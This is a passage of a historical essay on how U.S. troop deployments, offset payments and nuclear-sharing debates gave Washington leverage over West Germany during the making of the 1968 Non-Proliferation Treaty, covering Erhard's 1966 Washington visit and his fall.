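# American leverage over West Germany and the charge of "atomic complicity" in the making of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

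## Why did West Germany depend on the United States in the 1960s?

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to hand them over. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the core text between themselves in late 1966, before Washington showed it to its allies. The ally with most at stake was the Federal Republic of Germany, or West Germany, whose government in Bonn signed only in November 1969, after three years of argument at home and with the Americans. In February 1967 its chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly accused the two superpowers of "atomic complicity". West Germany relied on the United States to guarantee its survival, which made the accusation awkward, and the origins of this position go back to the end of the Second World War.

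### A divided country under foreign guard

The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union occupied Germany in 1945 and never agreed on a peace treaty. In 1949 the three western zones became the Federal Republic, or West Germany, and the Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic, or East Germany. West Germany refused to recognise the eastern state and declared reunification the first aim of its foreign policy, but could not achieve it alone. When the Western Allies ended their occupation in 1955 and brought West Germany into NATO, they kept their rights over Berlin and over any final settlement for Germany as a whole. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, told French leaders that the United States would remain an "essential participant in all matters affecting German reunification and Berlin", according to the State Department's summary of its records on Germany for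 1964 to 1968.

Berlin was West Germany's most vulnerable point. West Berlin lay more than a hundred kilometres inside East Germany, and American, British and French garrisons held it under occupation rights dating from 1945. Bonn could not defend the city or even station its own soldiers there. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev issued an ultimatum over Berlin in November 1958, and East Germany built the Wall in 1961. In June 1968 the East Germans were still trying to limit West German access to the city, and Rusk met senior Soviet representatives three times to insist on Allied rights. The bill by which Bonn asked parliament to approve the NPT, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973), still had a special clause preserving those rights in West Berlin, including those concerning demilitarisation.

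Roughly a quarter of a million American servicemen were stationed in West Germany in the mid-1960s, and Bonn had promised to offset their foreign exchange cost, mainly by buying American arms. American nuclear weapons had been there since March 1955, according to the Defense Department's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978). The National Security Archive puts the peak American stockpile in Europe at 8,000 weapons in the 1960s, while the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Removes Nuclear Weapons From German Base, Documents Indicate* puts it at 7,300 in 1971. West Germany, as the front line, held the largest share. George McGhee, the American ambassador in Bonn, called it "actually the third largest nuclear country in the world", as quoted in a later National Security Archive collection. That would mean there were more warheads in West Germany than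 in Britain's entire arsenal.

The United States owned the nuclear warheads in West Germany and kept custody of them, and only the American president could release them for use. West German forces had launchers but no warheads of their own. Bonn sought no formal agreement about storing the warheads. Arkin and Burr, who traced American nuclear deployments abroad between 1945 and 1977, found that host governments did not always know the weapons were there.

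*The Germans and the Nuclear Question* (Krieger, 1995) starts from NATO's 1950s strategy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States threatened an early nuclear response even to a limited attack. West Germany had little say in such a strike and practically no advance knowledge of when, where or on what scale it would come. Many of the weapons were short-range and would have exploded on German soil. Once the Soviet Union acquired missiles that could reach American cities, German leaders had reason to doubt that a president would start a nuclear war on their behalf. West Germany thus relied on an American promise that was losing credibility, and keeping it would probably have destroyed the country.

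The dependence was partly mutual. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a study of American policy towards West Germany and Israel, stresses that allied troops both protected Bonn and restricted what it could do by itself. But she argues that Washington had only limited means of punishing West Germany. American officials needed the country on their side in the Cold War and feared that treating it badly would push its voters towards neutrality or a wish to recover lost territory.

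### What Adenauer gave up in 1954

Konrad Adenauer, chancellor from 1949 to 1963, accepted limits on West German arms as part of the deal that brought his country into NATO. He made the promise in London on 3 October 1954, and the Western European Union, a defence pact of seven states including Britain and France, wrote it into a protocol on 23 October. In the text published by German History in Documents and Insights as *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), the Federal Republic undertook "not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons, chemical weapons or biological weapons". Adenauer also gave up making long-range missiles, larger warships and strategic bombers, though the pact's council could lift those bans by a two-thirds vote if NATO's supreme commander saw a military need. The protocol has no procedure for lifting the ban on atomic, biological and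 chemical weapons.

Adenauer's undertaking on atomic weapons covers only their manufacture on West German territory. The annexed definition of an "atomic weapon" includes any part or material especially designed for one, but excludes everything in civilian use or in scientific, medical and industrial research, so reactors were allowed. The editors' introduction to the document describes Bonn as having renounced the development, production and use of atomic weapons, which is more than Adenauer promised. He did not promise to refuse a weapon made by others, to stay out of joint ownership, or to refrain from helping to build one abroad.

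In November 1954 Woodrow Wyatt, a Labour member of the British parliament, pointed out that the new agreements did not specifically limit West German stocks of atomic weapons, and asked for an extra protocol. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, answered that an existing article gave an adequate method of control (Hansard, 1954). Early in 1957 the French offered to develop and produce nuclear warheads jointly with Bonn, but nothing came of the offer. Krieger considers that the project would have been legal because the 1954 promise covered only weapons built on German soil.

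Checks were also limited. The Western European Union's arms control agency was responsible for them, but in December 1968 the British minister Fred Mulley told parliament that the agency was not then carrying out any checks on atomic weapons (Hansard, 1968). Euratom, the European atomic energy community, did inspect West German civilian nuclear plants.

This dependence mattered largely because West Germany had a nuclear industry. American analysts reported in June 1963 that they saw no sign of a West German weapons plan, but that large power reactors and plants for extracting plutonium from spent fuel would bring the country to the threshold of a weapons capability. By 1966 they estimated that it could produce enough fissile material for a bomb within two years. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* show that American officials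 worried about the future and about Adenauer's successors. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn found no deliberate intention to build a bomb, only some leaders who kept the possibility at the back of their minds. Two months later President John F. Kennedy told the British defence minister that if Germany started a programme, the United States would have to reconsider stationing forces in Europe and "might even have to 'haul out'".

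### The Multilateral Force

The United States also tried to keep West Germany from building a bomb by offering it a share in NATO nuclear weapons. Under the proposed Multilateral Force (MLF), NATO members would jointly own a fleet of missile-carrying ships with mixed crews, and Bonn would have no nuclear weapons of its own. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he favoured the fleet partly because it would weaken any German push for a national arsenal. The Soviets expected the opposite, and the diplomat Georgi Kornienko argued that physical contact with the weapons would expose West Germany to "the nuclear disease". America's other allies also disliked German participation, and in Krieger's account the British sabotaged the scheme because they feared having to put their own weapons into a European pool on an equal footing with the French. The Johnson administration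 quietly dropped the plan. According to the State Department's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a background paper for Johnson's trip to Germany that April, many important Christian Democrats had seen the fleet as a way to regain the international standing they thought Germany deserved. The United States was now urging them to sign a treaty that would forbid such a fleet.

### What the treaty asked, and why Moscow wanted Bonn's name on it

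The NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Under Article II, these states promise not to accept nuclear weapons, or control over them, from anyone, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek help in making them. The ban also covers nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as digging canals, because they are indistinguishable from bombs. Article III requires these states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material, an obligation that the nuclear-weapon states do not share.

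In return, Article IV confirms every party's right to civilian nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. A state may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty was to run for 25 years, after which a conference would decide on extending it.

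Bonn's memorandum to the Deutscher Bundestag lists how the new promise went beyond the one Adenauer made in 1954. West Germany now gave up acquiring nuclear weapons and gaining direct or indirect control over them, as well as making them. The promise had no territorial limit, and Bonn made it to every party to the treaty, whereas Adenauer had made his only to allies.

That last change largely explains Moscow's interest. In 1954 West Germany had made its promise only to Western governments, which might one day decide that a German bomb suited them. Under the NPT it would make the promise to the Soviet Union as well. The Soviets remembered the German invasion, and a treaty signed by every small state but not by West Germany would have left out the country they most feared would get the bomb. Krieger warns against treating their motives as simple, though. Moscow used its own nuclear weapons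 in East Germany to justify keeping large forces there, which helped it hold eastern Europe, so removing all nuclear weapons from central Europe would have weakened it. The NPT avoided this problem because it let both superpowers leave their warheads where they were. Soviet concern about Germany also varied. In one conversation about the draft treaty, in the National Security Archive's files, Rusk said he had the impression that the Soviets were "less focused on Germany these days".

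### The European option

Bonn hoped that one way to gain a share in a nuclear force remained open. If western Europe ever united, the new state might have its own nuclear force, built on the French and perhaps the British arsenals, and West Germans would be among its citizens. Keeping that possibility open was called the European option. In early 1967 perhaps 70 Christian Democratic deputies opposed the treaty, partly because they thought it ruled this option out. Thomas Hughes, the State Department's intelligence chief, reported this to Rusk in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967), which names the main critics and their reasons.

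The American answer distinguished succession from transfer. If France and West Germany merged into one federal state, that state could inherit France's bombs, because no country would have transferred them. The new state would have to control all its own defence and the foreign policy that went with it, though member governments could keep other powers. If France remained a separate country but gave a joint European force a share in its weapons, that would be a forbidden transfer. But Kurt Birrenbach, a leading Christian Democratic deputy, thought a true federation highly unlikely and hoped instead for a looser central body that might in time take charge of a common force. The Americans had therefore kept open the version of the option that Birrenbach, one of its chief German advocates, least expected to see. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, was unbothered and told journalists that a united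 Europe would not be bound by commitments made before it existed.

### People and dates

Lyndon Johnson was president from November 1963 to January 1969, with Rusk as secretary of state throughout and Robert McNamara as defence secretary until early 1968. McNamara argued with the Germans over offset payments as early as 1964. Ludwig Erhard, who succeeded Adenauer as chancellor, got on warmly with Johnson. But he was in political trouble when he went to Washington in September 1966, and he came home without an agreement on the payments and fell from office the next month.

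Kiesinger, a Christian Democrat, then formed the Grand Coalition with the Social Democrats. Hughes's analysts counted him as a supporter of the treaty, provided Bonn obtained certain assurances, but he never approved it as chancellor. His foreign minister, Brandt, the Social Democratic leader and former mayor of West Berlin, pressed for signature. Kiesinger's finance minister, Franz Josef Strauss, led the Christian Social Union, the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party. Strauss had ordered the first nuclear launchers as defence minister in 1958, and in February 1967 he wrote to Kiesinger that he would "fight against" the treaty. These disputes eventually paralysed the cabinet, according to the historian Andreas Lutsch in the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*.

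The main events, in order:

- 23 October 1954: Adenauer's renunciation becomes part of the Paris agreements, which take effect in May 1955.
- November 1958: Khrushchev issues his ultimatum over Berlin.
- October to December 1966: Erhard falls, and Kiesinger forms the Grand Coalition.
- 16 December 1966: Bonn receives the text of Articles I and II on which American and Soviet negotiators have agreed.
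- February 1967: Kiesinger speaks of "atomic complicity".
- 24 August 1967: the United States and the Soviet Union present identical drafts in Geneva, still without an article on inspection.
- 18 January 1968: the two governments present a complete draft.
- 1 July 1968: the NPT opens for signature.
- August 1968: Soviet forces crush the reform movement in Czechoslovakia, and the quarrel in Bonn sharpens.
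- 28 November 1969: West Germany signs, two months after the election that makes Brandt chancellor.
- 5 March 1970: the treaty enters into force.
- 20 February 1974: the Bundestag votes on ratification.
- 2 May 1975: West Germany completes ratification with a declaration, which Kuentzel (2014), in *Bonn und die Bombe*, reprints.

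## How did troops and offset payments give Washington a hold on Bonn?

The American servicemen who guarded West Germany also spent money there, and by the early 1960s officials in Washington saw this spending as a danger to the dollar. They could therefore tell Bonn that the United States might no longer be able to afford the troops, an argument that had little to do with strategy.

### From a soldier's pay to American gold

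The United States paid its soldiers in dollars, which they changed into marks at German banks to cover rent and other local expenses. The army did the same on a far larger scale to pay its German workers, landlords and suppliers. The banks could not use so many dollars and sold them to the Bundesbank, the West German central bank. Under Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, the Bundesbank had to hold the mark at an agreed price against the dollar, and when dollars were plentiful it could do that only by buying them.

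The United States had promised to give foreign central banks gold for their dollars at $35 an ounce, so each dollar in the Bundesbank's reserves was a claim on the American gold stock. In the mid-1960s the garrison cost about $725 million a year in foreign exchange, enough to buy roughly 640 tonnes of gold at that price. The United States could keep its promise as long as few holders asked at once, but a central bank that began to doubt the promise would want its gold before the others came for theirs. Schwartz, in *NATO, Europe, and the Johnson Administration*, describes how Charles de Gaulle, the French president, attacked the system by converting his country's reserves into gold.

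Zimmermann's *The Search for Autonomy* (2008) dates the trouble from 1958, when American payments deficits (more dollars leaving the country than coming back) and a shrinking gold reserve exposed the dollar's weakness. Kennedy compared the problem with the nuclear threat, but he ruled out most of the remedies. In his first message to Congress on the subject, he promised to hold the gold price, impose no exchange controls on trade and investment, and continue national security programmes (Zimmermann, *Offset and Monetary Policy During the Kennedy Administration, 1961-1962*, 2013). To keep the troops in West Germany and let American firms go on investing abroad, Washington needed another way to bring some of the dollars home, and the obvious one was for the West Germans to spend them in the United States.

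The Bundesbank had its own reasons to dislike the inflow of dollars. It bought them with newly created marks, which pushed up prices at home, and it had a legal duty to keep prices stable. Otmar Emminger, one of its directors, warned in January 1960 that each new foreign exchange surplus moved the economy further out of the central bank's control. The Bundesbank could have asked for gold in exchange for its dollars, which gave the West Germans leverage of their own. The garrison put the dollar at risk only because the Bundesbank might one day lose patience. Washington therefore needed German goodwill on money while Bonn needed American goodwill on defence. Bonn's need was much greater, because it risked losing its protection against the Soviet army, while Washington risked losing gold.

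### The agreements of 1961, 1962 and 1964

Roswell Gilpatric, the American deputy secretary of defence, and Strauss, then the West German defence minister, signed the first offset agreement on 24 October 1961, ten weeks after the Berlin Wall went up. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, in the State Department's published records, gives the text. Under the agreement, the two countries would set up a joint supply system for their armed forces, with shared research costs, American procurement services, depots, and sales of American war stocks already in Europe. German payments under this system were to be large enough to offset what the American forces spent in Germany.

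The memorandum gives no total for the purchases. Reporting from London a few days later, the *New York Times* put them at about $600 million, according to Papers Past's *West Germany to Buy U.S. Arms*, a contemporary agency report. The memorandum made German payments depend on the number of American troops, and if Washington sent more, the two governments would "consider methods" of adjusting the payments. Nothing in it allowed the United States to remove troops if Germany paid less, and American officials added that condition later.

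At first the arrangement suited both sides reasonably well, because the West German army was growing fast and Bonn would have had to buy weapons somewhere. A second agreement in 1962 covered the calendar years 1963 and 1964, but it was vague and soon caused a quarrel. In July 1963 the embassy in Bonn feared that the Germans would read a new joint report as accepting payments of only $1,000 million over the two years. Washington drafted a letter for McNamara to hand to the new defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, to make "absolutely clear" that it expected the full $1,300 million, as the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Germany* records. The demand covered both orders, which committed the Germans to American weapons, and payments, which brought the dollars back.

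The Pentagon and the Treasury ran the agreements, and diplomats had little part in them. Henry Kuss of the Pentagon and Charles Sullivan of the Treasury flew regularly to Bonn to discuss projects with the West German defence ministry. In August 1962, American embassy officers wrote that they no longer tried to keep up with "the machinations of Messrs. Kuss and Sullivan", as Zimmermann quotes in *The Bargain Slowly Unravels* (2013). The embassy warned that nobody was considering the deals' political effects. That omission mattered in 1966, when the agreements helped to destabilize a friendly West German government.

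Erhard personally committed to continuing the existing agreements when he first met Johnson as president, in December 1963. In 1964 McNamara and von Hassel signed a protocol that ran until the middle of 1967. According to Zimmermann's *The Culmination of the Burden-Sharing Conflict* (2013), most German experts who worked on the agreements knew by early 1965 that buying enough American weapons to offset the full cost after 1967 was practically impossible. They doubted that Bonn could reach even the targets for 1965 to 1967 without counting purchases other than arms, which the Americans had always resisted. At a cabinet meeting in March 1966, ministers and Bundesbank officials concluded that Bonn could not honour the agreement without a supplementary budget.

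By then the German army had less use for the goods. The Germans thought American officials were pressing Bonn to buy weapons it did not need. Erhard later told his party that Bonn had also fallen behind because weapons technology was changing and the defence budget was too small.

### One year in figures

McNamara gave Johnson the figures by telephone on the evening of 26 September 1966, in a call transcribed by the Office of the Historian as *Telephone Conversation Between President Johnson and Secretary of Defense McNamara*. The foreign exchange cost of the American forces in Germany had averaged $725 million a year in 1965 and 1966. Johnson said that the United States was short $650 million "on account of them", and McNamara agreed. If both men meant the calendar year, German purchases had so far covered about $75 million, or a tenth of the cost.

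| Millions of dollars a year | 1966 | 1967–1971, as McNamara forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange cost of US forces in Germany | 725 | 850 |
| German offset | about 75 so far (the difference) | 350 (Bonn's offer) |
| Shortfall | 650 | 500 |

The Germans proposed to close part of the gap for 1966 by converting $250 million of short-term American debt held by the Bundesbank into medium-term debt. This would bring no new money to the United States, but for several years it would keep the Germans from exchanging those dollars for gold. The conversion would reduce the $650 million gap to $400 million, and the two sides were also disputing a "hundred-odd million" in the accounts. Johnson therefore guessed, and McNamara agreed, that the shortfall would come down to three or four hundred million. McNamara knew how little the conversion amounted to, but he wanted to be able to tell Congress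 that the Germans had met their obligations, "even though it's by hocus-pocus".

The forecast for later years worried the Americans more. McNamara expected the cost to average $850 million a year because German prices and American military pay were both rising. Bonn wanted a five-year agreement in place of the two-year ones and offered to make purchases of $350 million a year, about two-fifths of that cost. The shortfall over five years would have been $2.5 billion, although McNamara thought he could reduce the cost somewhat.

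In October 1966 Erhard told his party's executive that West Germany still had to settle 3.6 billion marks, or $900 million, under the existing offset agreement by 1 July 1967. That was more than three-fifths of what the garrison cost the United States over two years, and about a fifth of the 18.5 billion marks that Bonn was planning for its 1967 defence budget.

Erhard disputed the American way of counting. According to minutes published by the party-linked Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, he told his party's executive that it was unfair to pick out the one item that favoured Germany. West Germany ran a large deficit in goods trade with the United States. When all payments were counted, including services, capital movements and offset purchases, the United States had a surplus with Germany of 2 billion marks in 1965. He also recalled that Bonn had repaid $600 million of postwar aid early, between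 1959 and 1961, to help the dollar.

This was a fair point about the bilateral accounts, but it did little to solve the American problem. Foreign central banks could exchange dollars for gold regardless of where those dollars had first gone, so the American deficit with the whole world mattered more than the deficit with any one country. The garrison was only one item in that deficit, but Washington could cut it by its own order, and West Germany, which benefited from it, could not easily object to being asked for help.

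### "No weapons offset/no troops"

Johnson publicly assured Erhard in the June 1965 *Joint Statement Following Discussions With Chancellor Erhard* that American forces would remain in Europe as long as its security required them and the Europeans wanted them there. Rusk said much the same at a press conference on 27 May 1966. But it became generally known in Bonn that McNamara had privately told von Hassel, at a meeting that May, that the United States would withdraw troops in proportion to any shortfall in German payments. No senior American official confirmed this, and McNamara never did so publicly.

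Erhard tried to get the threat disowned. On 10 June 1966, a day after talking with Rusk, he told a press conference that Rusk had assured him nobody could directly link the troops to German arms purchases. Rusk had given no such assurance. In *Telegram From the Mission in Berlin to the Department of State*, Ambassador McGhee told Washington that the subject had never come up at the meeting and that Erhard's statement was "of course not cricket", but he blamed the confusion on his own side. He wrote that there could not be "a separate McNamara policy" on such a matter. McGhee had no objection to strong private pressure, which he said had worked reasonably well in the past, as long as it stopped short of threatening withdrawals, but he thought public criticism did harm. After McNamara made another statement about the agreement on 11 June, the newspaper *Die Welt* led with an article headed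 "McNamara's heavy hand".

On 5 July Erhard put the request in writing, asking Johnson not to link troops to offset and to count payments for things other than weapons. Johnson had not replied by late August, when Francis Bator, in his *Briefing Memorandum From the President's Deputy Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, asked him what the policy was for. Bator called it "no weapons offset/no troops" and showed that it suited only one of two possible aims.

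If Johnson wanted fewer troops in Germany, it made sense to insist on another full offset in weapons. Bonn could not pay for one, so the Germans would have to ask for cuts, and the administration could then move to a cheaper posture without much resistance from the military chiefs or their friends in Congress. Bator labelled this "get the Germans to invite us out". If Johnson wanted to keep most of the troops and protect the dollar, he should let the Germans count civilian goods and long-term bonds toward the offset, and negotiate over troop levels together with the British, who were threatening cuts of their own.

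Bator argued for the second course. He thought that the Germans would refuse to yield to the threat and that Washington would then have to "carry it out or back down". Withdrawing troops for openly financial reasons would seem to prove de Gaulle right that the British and Americans cared more for their pocketbooks than for Europe's safety. It would also give up cuts that Washington might have traded for Soviet withdrawals. He warned that imposing cuts on Bonn might topple Erhard and perhaps bring in a government closer to de Gaulle. McNamara had favoured the hard line in the past, and George Ball, the under secretary of state, wanted a change.

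Johnson moved some way towards Bator's view. On 25 August he wrote to Erhard to propose trilateral talks, in which American, British and West German ministers would look at troop levels and their cost together. In *Message From President Johnson to Prime Minister Wilson*, sent in the same days, he said he feared "an unraveling in NATO" and listed among the causes both Erhard's budget troubles and his own difficulties with Congress. But he had not given up the other aim. On the telephone with McNamara a month later, he suggested using Erhard's visit to Washington, then under way, to "make him tell us that he cannot afford to have our troops there". McNamara said this was exactly right, and that he had already worked on von Hassel along those lines in Paris in July.

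The exchange complicates the idea that Washington had a hold over Bonn. A threat to withdraw troops works on an ally who believes that paying will keep them in place, but McNamara wanted to move some of them whatever Bonn paid. He told Johnson that pulling everyone out was "inconceivable", since bringing them back would take a month or more, far longer than the warning that others expected of a Soviet attack. But the United States could return 55,000 soldiers and half the air force within two weeks, and he did not believe that the Soviet Union could go from calm to a full invasion faster than that. His willingness to withdraw some troops made the threat more believable, but it also meant that Bonn might have lost them even if it had paid in full.

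### Mansfield's resolution

On 31 August 1966, less than four weeks before Erhard's visit, Senator Mike Mansfield, the Democratic majority leader, introduced a resolution calling for a substantial reduction in American forces permanently stationed in Europe. Twelve fellow members of the Senate Democratic Policy Committee sponsored it with him, according to Papers Past's *Call To Cut U.S. Forces In Europe*, a Reuter report from Washington. The resolution would have expressed the Senate's opinion but had no binding force. The White House replied that it "would not be a helpful step at this time", and on 8 September Johnson told reporters that Senate resolutions could not settle the question, according to a note by the Office of the Historian.

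Johnson opposed the resolution, but it helped him with the Germans. Other cabinet members could contradict McNamara's threat, but no assurance from Rusk could bind Mansfield, who led the president's own party in the Senate. American negotiators could now present German payments as a friendly president's means of holding off an unfriendly Congress. The pressure on Johnson was real and shaped what he would accept from Bonn. When McNamara spoke of "hocus-pocus", he hoped to satisfy Mansfield with it. A later official paper, the Office of the Historian's *German Offset Problem*, gives the same two reasons for needing a good agreement with Bonn: pressure in Congress for withdrawals and the payments deficit.

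Erhard understood the argument and repeated it to his party. He said Johnson feared that if Harold Wilson, the British prime minister, announced on 14 October that he was withdrawing some British troops from Germany, Mansfield and Senator William Fulbright would ask why the United States should keep 330,000 men in Europe. Erhard did not think the president was trying to trick him.

Mansfield dropped the resolution for the year on 18 October but promised to bring it back in the next Congress. By then 32 other senators had joined him, as Papers Past's *Cut Urged By Mansfield* reports, so a third of the Senate supported it.

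### Erhard in Washington

Erhard had wanted to see Johnson alone before agreeing to any three-way conference. Replying to Johnson's proposal in *Letter From Chancellor Erhard to President Johnson*, he wrote that such a conference would need thorough preparation and that the president's "advice and support" would be especially valuable to him in his "present difficult situation". The Office of the Historian's *Summary* of the American records describes Erhard's trip as an attempt to play "the American card", meaning that a successful meeting with Johnson might rescue him at home.

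Erhard arrived with his foreign minister, Gerhard Schröder, and von Hassel. Karl Blessing, the president of the Bundesbank, was in Washington for the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Erhard could not formally include him in the talks but consulted him throughout, because only the Bundesbank could supply money that was not in the budget.

Erhard later told his party that he had asked for relief on the existing agreement and a different kind of agreement to follow it. He insisted that West Germany would keep its word on the 3.6 billion marks, but asked whether the Americans might consent to delay some of the payments, given the state of his budget and Bonn's past help for the dollar. He said there could be no further agreement of the same form and size after July 1967. Bonn wanted purchases other than weapons to count, and it wanted to end the link he summarised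 as "troops here, money here". Schröder also asked McNamara whether Johnson would state during the visit that he would withdraw no troops until 1969 or 1970. McNamara answered that the president would almost certainly not make that decision now and would want the three governments to study it.

The main talks, on 26 and 27 September, went badly from the start. The Germans kept postponing the first afternoon's session with McNamara and his colleagues until the Americans called it off. McNamara thought that his visitors "didn't know what they wanted to do", and admitted that the Americans were not much better prepared, since each of them had a different idea. At about six o'clock von Hassel rang and asked to come round. He said that Erhard had not made up his mind and that the ideas he wanted to pass on were his own, but McNamara assumed that the chancellor had sent him to test them. An hour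 or so later McNamara described the proposals to Johnson by phone: the conversion of $250 million in short-term debt, an extra billion marks for the 1967 defence budget, a six-month delay in placing the remaining orders, and the five-year offer of $350 million. Bonn had also suggested repaying an American loan early, but McNamara had turned that down.

Neither Johnson nor McNamara gave Erhard what he had come for. Johnson did not release him from the existing agreement and made no promise about troop numbers. The two governments agreed only to take the question to trilateral talks, which settled it in 1967. Washington also kept pressing Bonn for more help in Vietnam. Johnson and Erhard fully agreed only on improving relations between West Germany and the Soviet Union.

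At their last meeting, Johnson and Erhard initialled a plan for a direct telecommunications line between Washington and Bonn and reviewed the communiqué. Erhard objected to a reference to Italian proposals on technology until Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow explained that Erhard's own ministers had already accepted it. Erhard did get the words "cold war" removed, which he said communist propaganda constantly attached to West Germany. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* covers these matters in some detail, though they were minor compared with the threat to Erhard's political future.

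### The nuclear question on the same visit

That summer Erhard had also indirectly asked Johnson for a new pledge that a non-proliferation treaty would not rule out "a joint integrated nuclear force" at some later date. Bator warned Johnson that a full reply without the pledge would bring another inquiry within 48 hours, while a reply with it would limit American freedom in the negotiations. He suggested that one option was to say nothing and leave the subject for September.

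McGhee had already advised telling the Germans that a force in which they shared ownership of the weapons looked very unlikely. In July, in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Germany to the Department of State*, he proposed offering them a seat on a small NATO committee with broad powers over nuclear planning. He saw some chance of a treaty if they accepted this instead of shared ownership, but thought they might otherwise one day become the main holdout.

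The visit produced no pledge that Erhard could show his party. He told its executive on 7 October that the troop question naturally led to nuclear defence and deterrence, but nobody could achieve in a day and a half what the disarmament conference in Geneva had failed to do in many months.

Nobody in Washington seems to have made the troops conditional on the treaty during these months. McNamara's threat concerned payments. McGhee proposed separate approaches to offset, troop levels and non-proliferation, and recommended an inducement for the treaty. Bator did discuss both subjects in one memorandum, but there the German side had made the request about the nuclear force, and the question was how much to grant. McNamara's threat still had an indirect bearing on the treaty, because West German ministers had now learned that senior Americans would discuss removing troops over money, and they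 could draw their own conclusions about what else might put the troops at risk.

### Why Erhard fell

Erhard flew home on 28 September. *Erhard Home* (1966), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the *Press*, says he told the ministers at the airport that one could "talk tough to the Americans" without offending them. But Hillenbrand (1985), who had been McGhee's deputy in Bonn, recalled in the interview *Martin Hillenbrand ca. 1985* that Erhard came back "in a state of semi-shock", that German correspondents reported a humiliation, and that Johnson's pressure was the last straw.

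Hillenbrand is a reliable source on how Bonn received the news but not on what happened in America, since he had not travelled with Erhard. He places the pressure at Johnson's ranch in Texas, after the Washington talks, but Erhard had been to the ranch in December 1963, and in 1966 he was back in Bonn the day after his talks with Johnson ended. Hillenbrand also acknowledges that domestic problems played a part and that Erhard's position was already weakening.

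Erhard's political position had been weakening for months. Polls that Bator cited to Johnson showed unqualified support for Erhard falling from 44 per cent in April to 30 per cent in July. On 6 July some 300 hecklers shouted him down at an election meeting in the industrial city of Gelsenkirchen, and he lost his temper and shouted back. North Rhine-Westphalia, the most populous state, voted on 10 July. The next day his party's executive discussed whether its coalition there could carry on with 101 seats to 99, according to a second volume extract from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Many Christian Democrats wanted closer ties with de Gaulle and thought Erhard too attached to Washington. Even Dean Acheson, a former American secretary of state who supported him, called him "a technician with popular appeal, and that's all" and compared him to Herbert Hoover, the president whom the Great Depression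 ruined.

A dispute over the budget brought down Erhard's government. The Bundesbank had tightened credit in 1965 and 1966 to restrain a boom that heavy government spending had helped to cause, and the recession that followed left Erhard short of revenue. On 27 October 1966 the Free Democrats, the small liberal party in his coalition, withdrew their ministers rather than accept higher taxes to balance the 1967 budget. His own party then chose Kiesinger to replace him.

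The offset debt was part of the budget problem, so American pressure and domestic causes cannot be neatly separated. Ministers had known since March that they could not pay without a supplementary budget. The only two alternatives, relief from Washington and help from the Bundesbank, both failed within a fortnight. Johnson refused relief, and the Bundesbank's council met on 6 October without reaching a final decision on helping Erhard. Zimmermann thinks that Erhard was by then too weak to make the bank agree, although he argued strongly that the alliance was in danger, and American threats made the argument credible. Kiesinger, who had the support of both large parties, later persuaded the Bundesbank with the same argument. This suggests that Erhard's weakness at home did more than the size of the American demand to make the problem insoluble for him.

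A more generous Johnson could probably have kept Erhard in office for some weeks or months longer. Postponing part of the 3.6 billion marks would have narrowed the budget gap that the Free Democrats refused to close with taxes, and a warm reception might have impressed his critics. But it seems unlikely that either would have saved him for long. The poor opinion polls, the lost votes in North Rhine-Westphalia and the quarrel with the Gaullists all came before the visit, and his rivals were waiting to replace him. Birrenbach had told an American official in early July that the offset issue could bring the government down. He was right in the sense that it took away Erhard's standing with the Americans, the one thing that still set him apart from his rivals.

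Bator's worst fear, a Gaullist government in Bonn, did not come true. After Kiesinger's first meeting with de Gaulle, Rostow assured Johnson that "Bonn's heart still belongs to Daddy". But Zimmermann shows that the offset quarrel had left a good deal of resentment. On 12 January 1967 Karl Schiller, the new economics minister and a Social Democrat, wrote to Kiesinger recommending that West Germany follow de Gaulle's example and help undermine the dollar's link to gold. Kiesinger did not take the advice. Zimmermann judges that following it would have brought down the monetary system at once.

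## How was the treaty's core text settled with Moscow before Bonn saw it?

In the last week of September 1966, while Erhard was asking Johnson for relief on the offset payments, American and Soviet negotiators were drafting the article that would decide whether West Germany could ever share ownership of a nuclear weapon. They reached a tentative text on 28 September, the day Erhard flew home. Washington rejected it, but by mid-December the two sides had another, and the Germans had seen none of the drafts in between.

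Robert Lambert follows the talks almost cable by cable in the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a secret internal history that the department has since declassified. The agency, ACDA, handled the treaty for Washington. Lambert tells the story from its side, but he was writing for colleagues and is willing to criticize them.

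### What the draft of August 1965 allowed

The United States presented a draft treaty on 17 August 1965 at the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva. The Americans and Soviets chaired the committee jointly, and West Germany had no seat. The draft barred nuclear powers from passing nuclear weapons into the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. It also barred any increase in the total number of states, or associations of states, that controlled nuclear weapons. The Americans defined control as the ability to fire a weapon without the agreement of an existing nuclear power.

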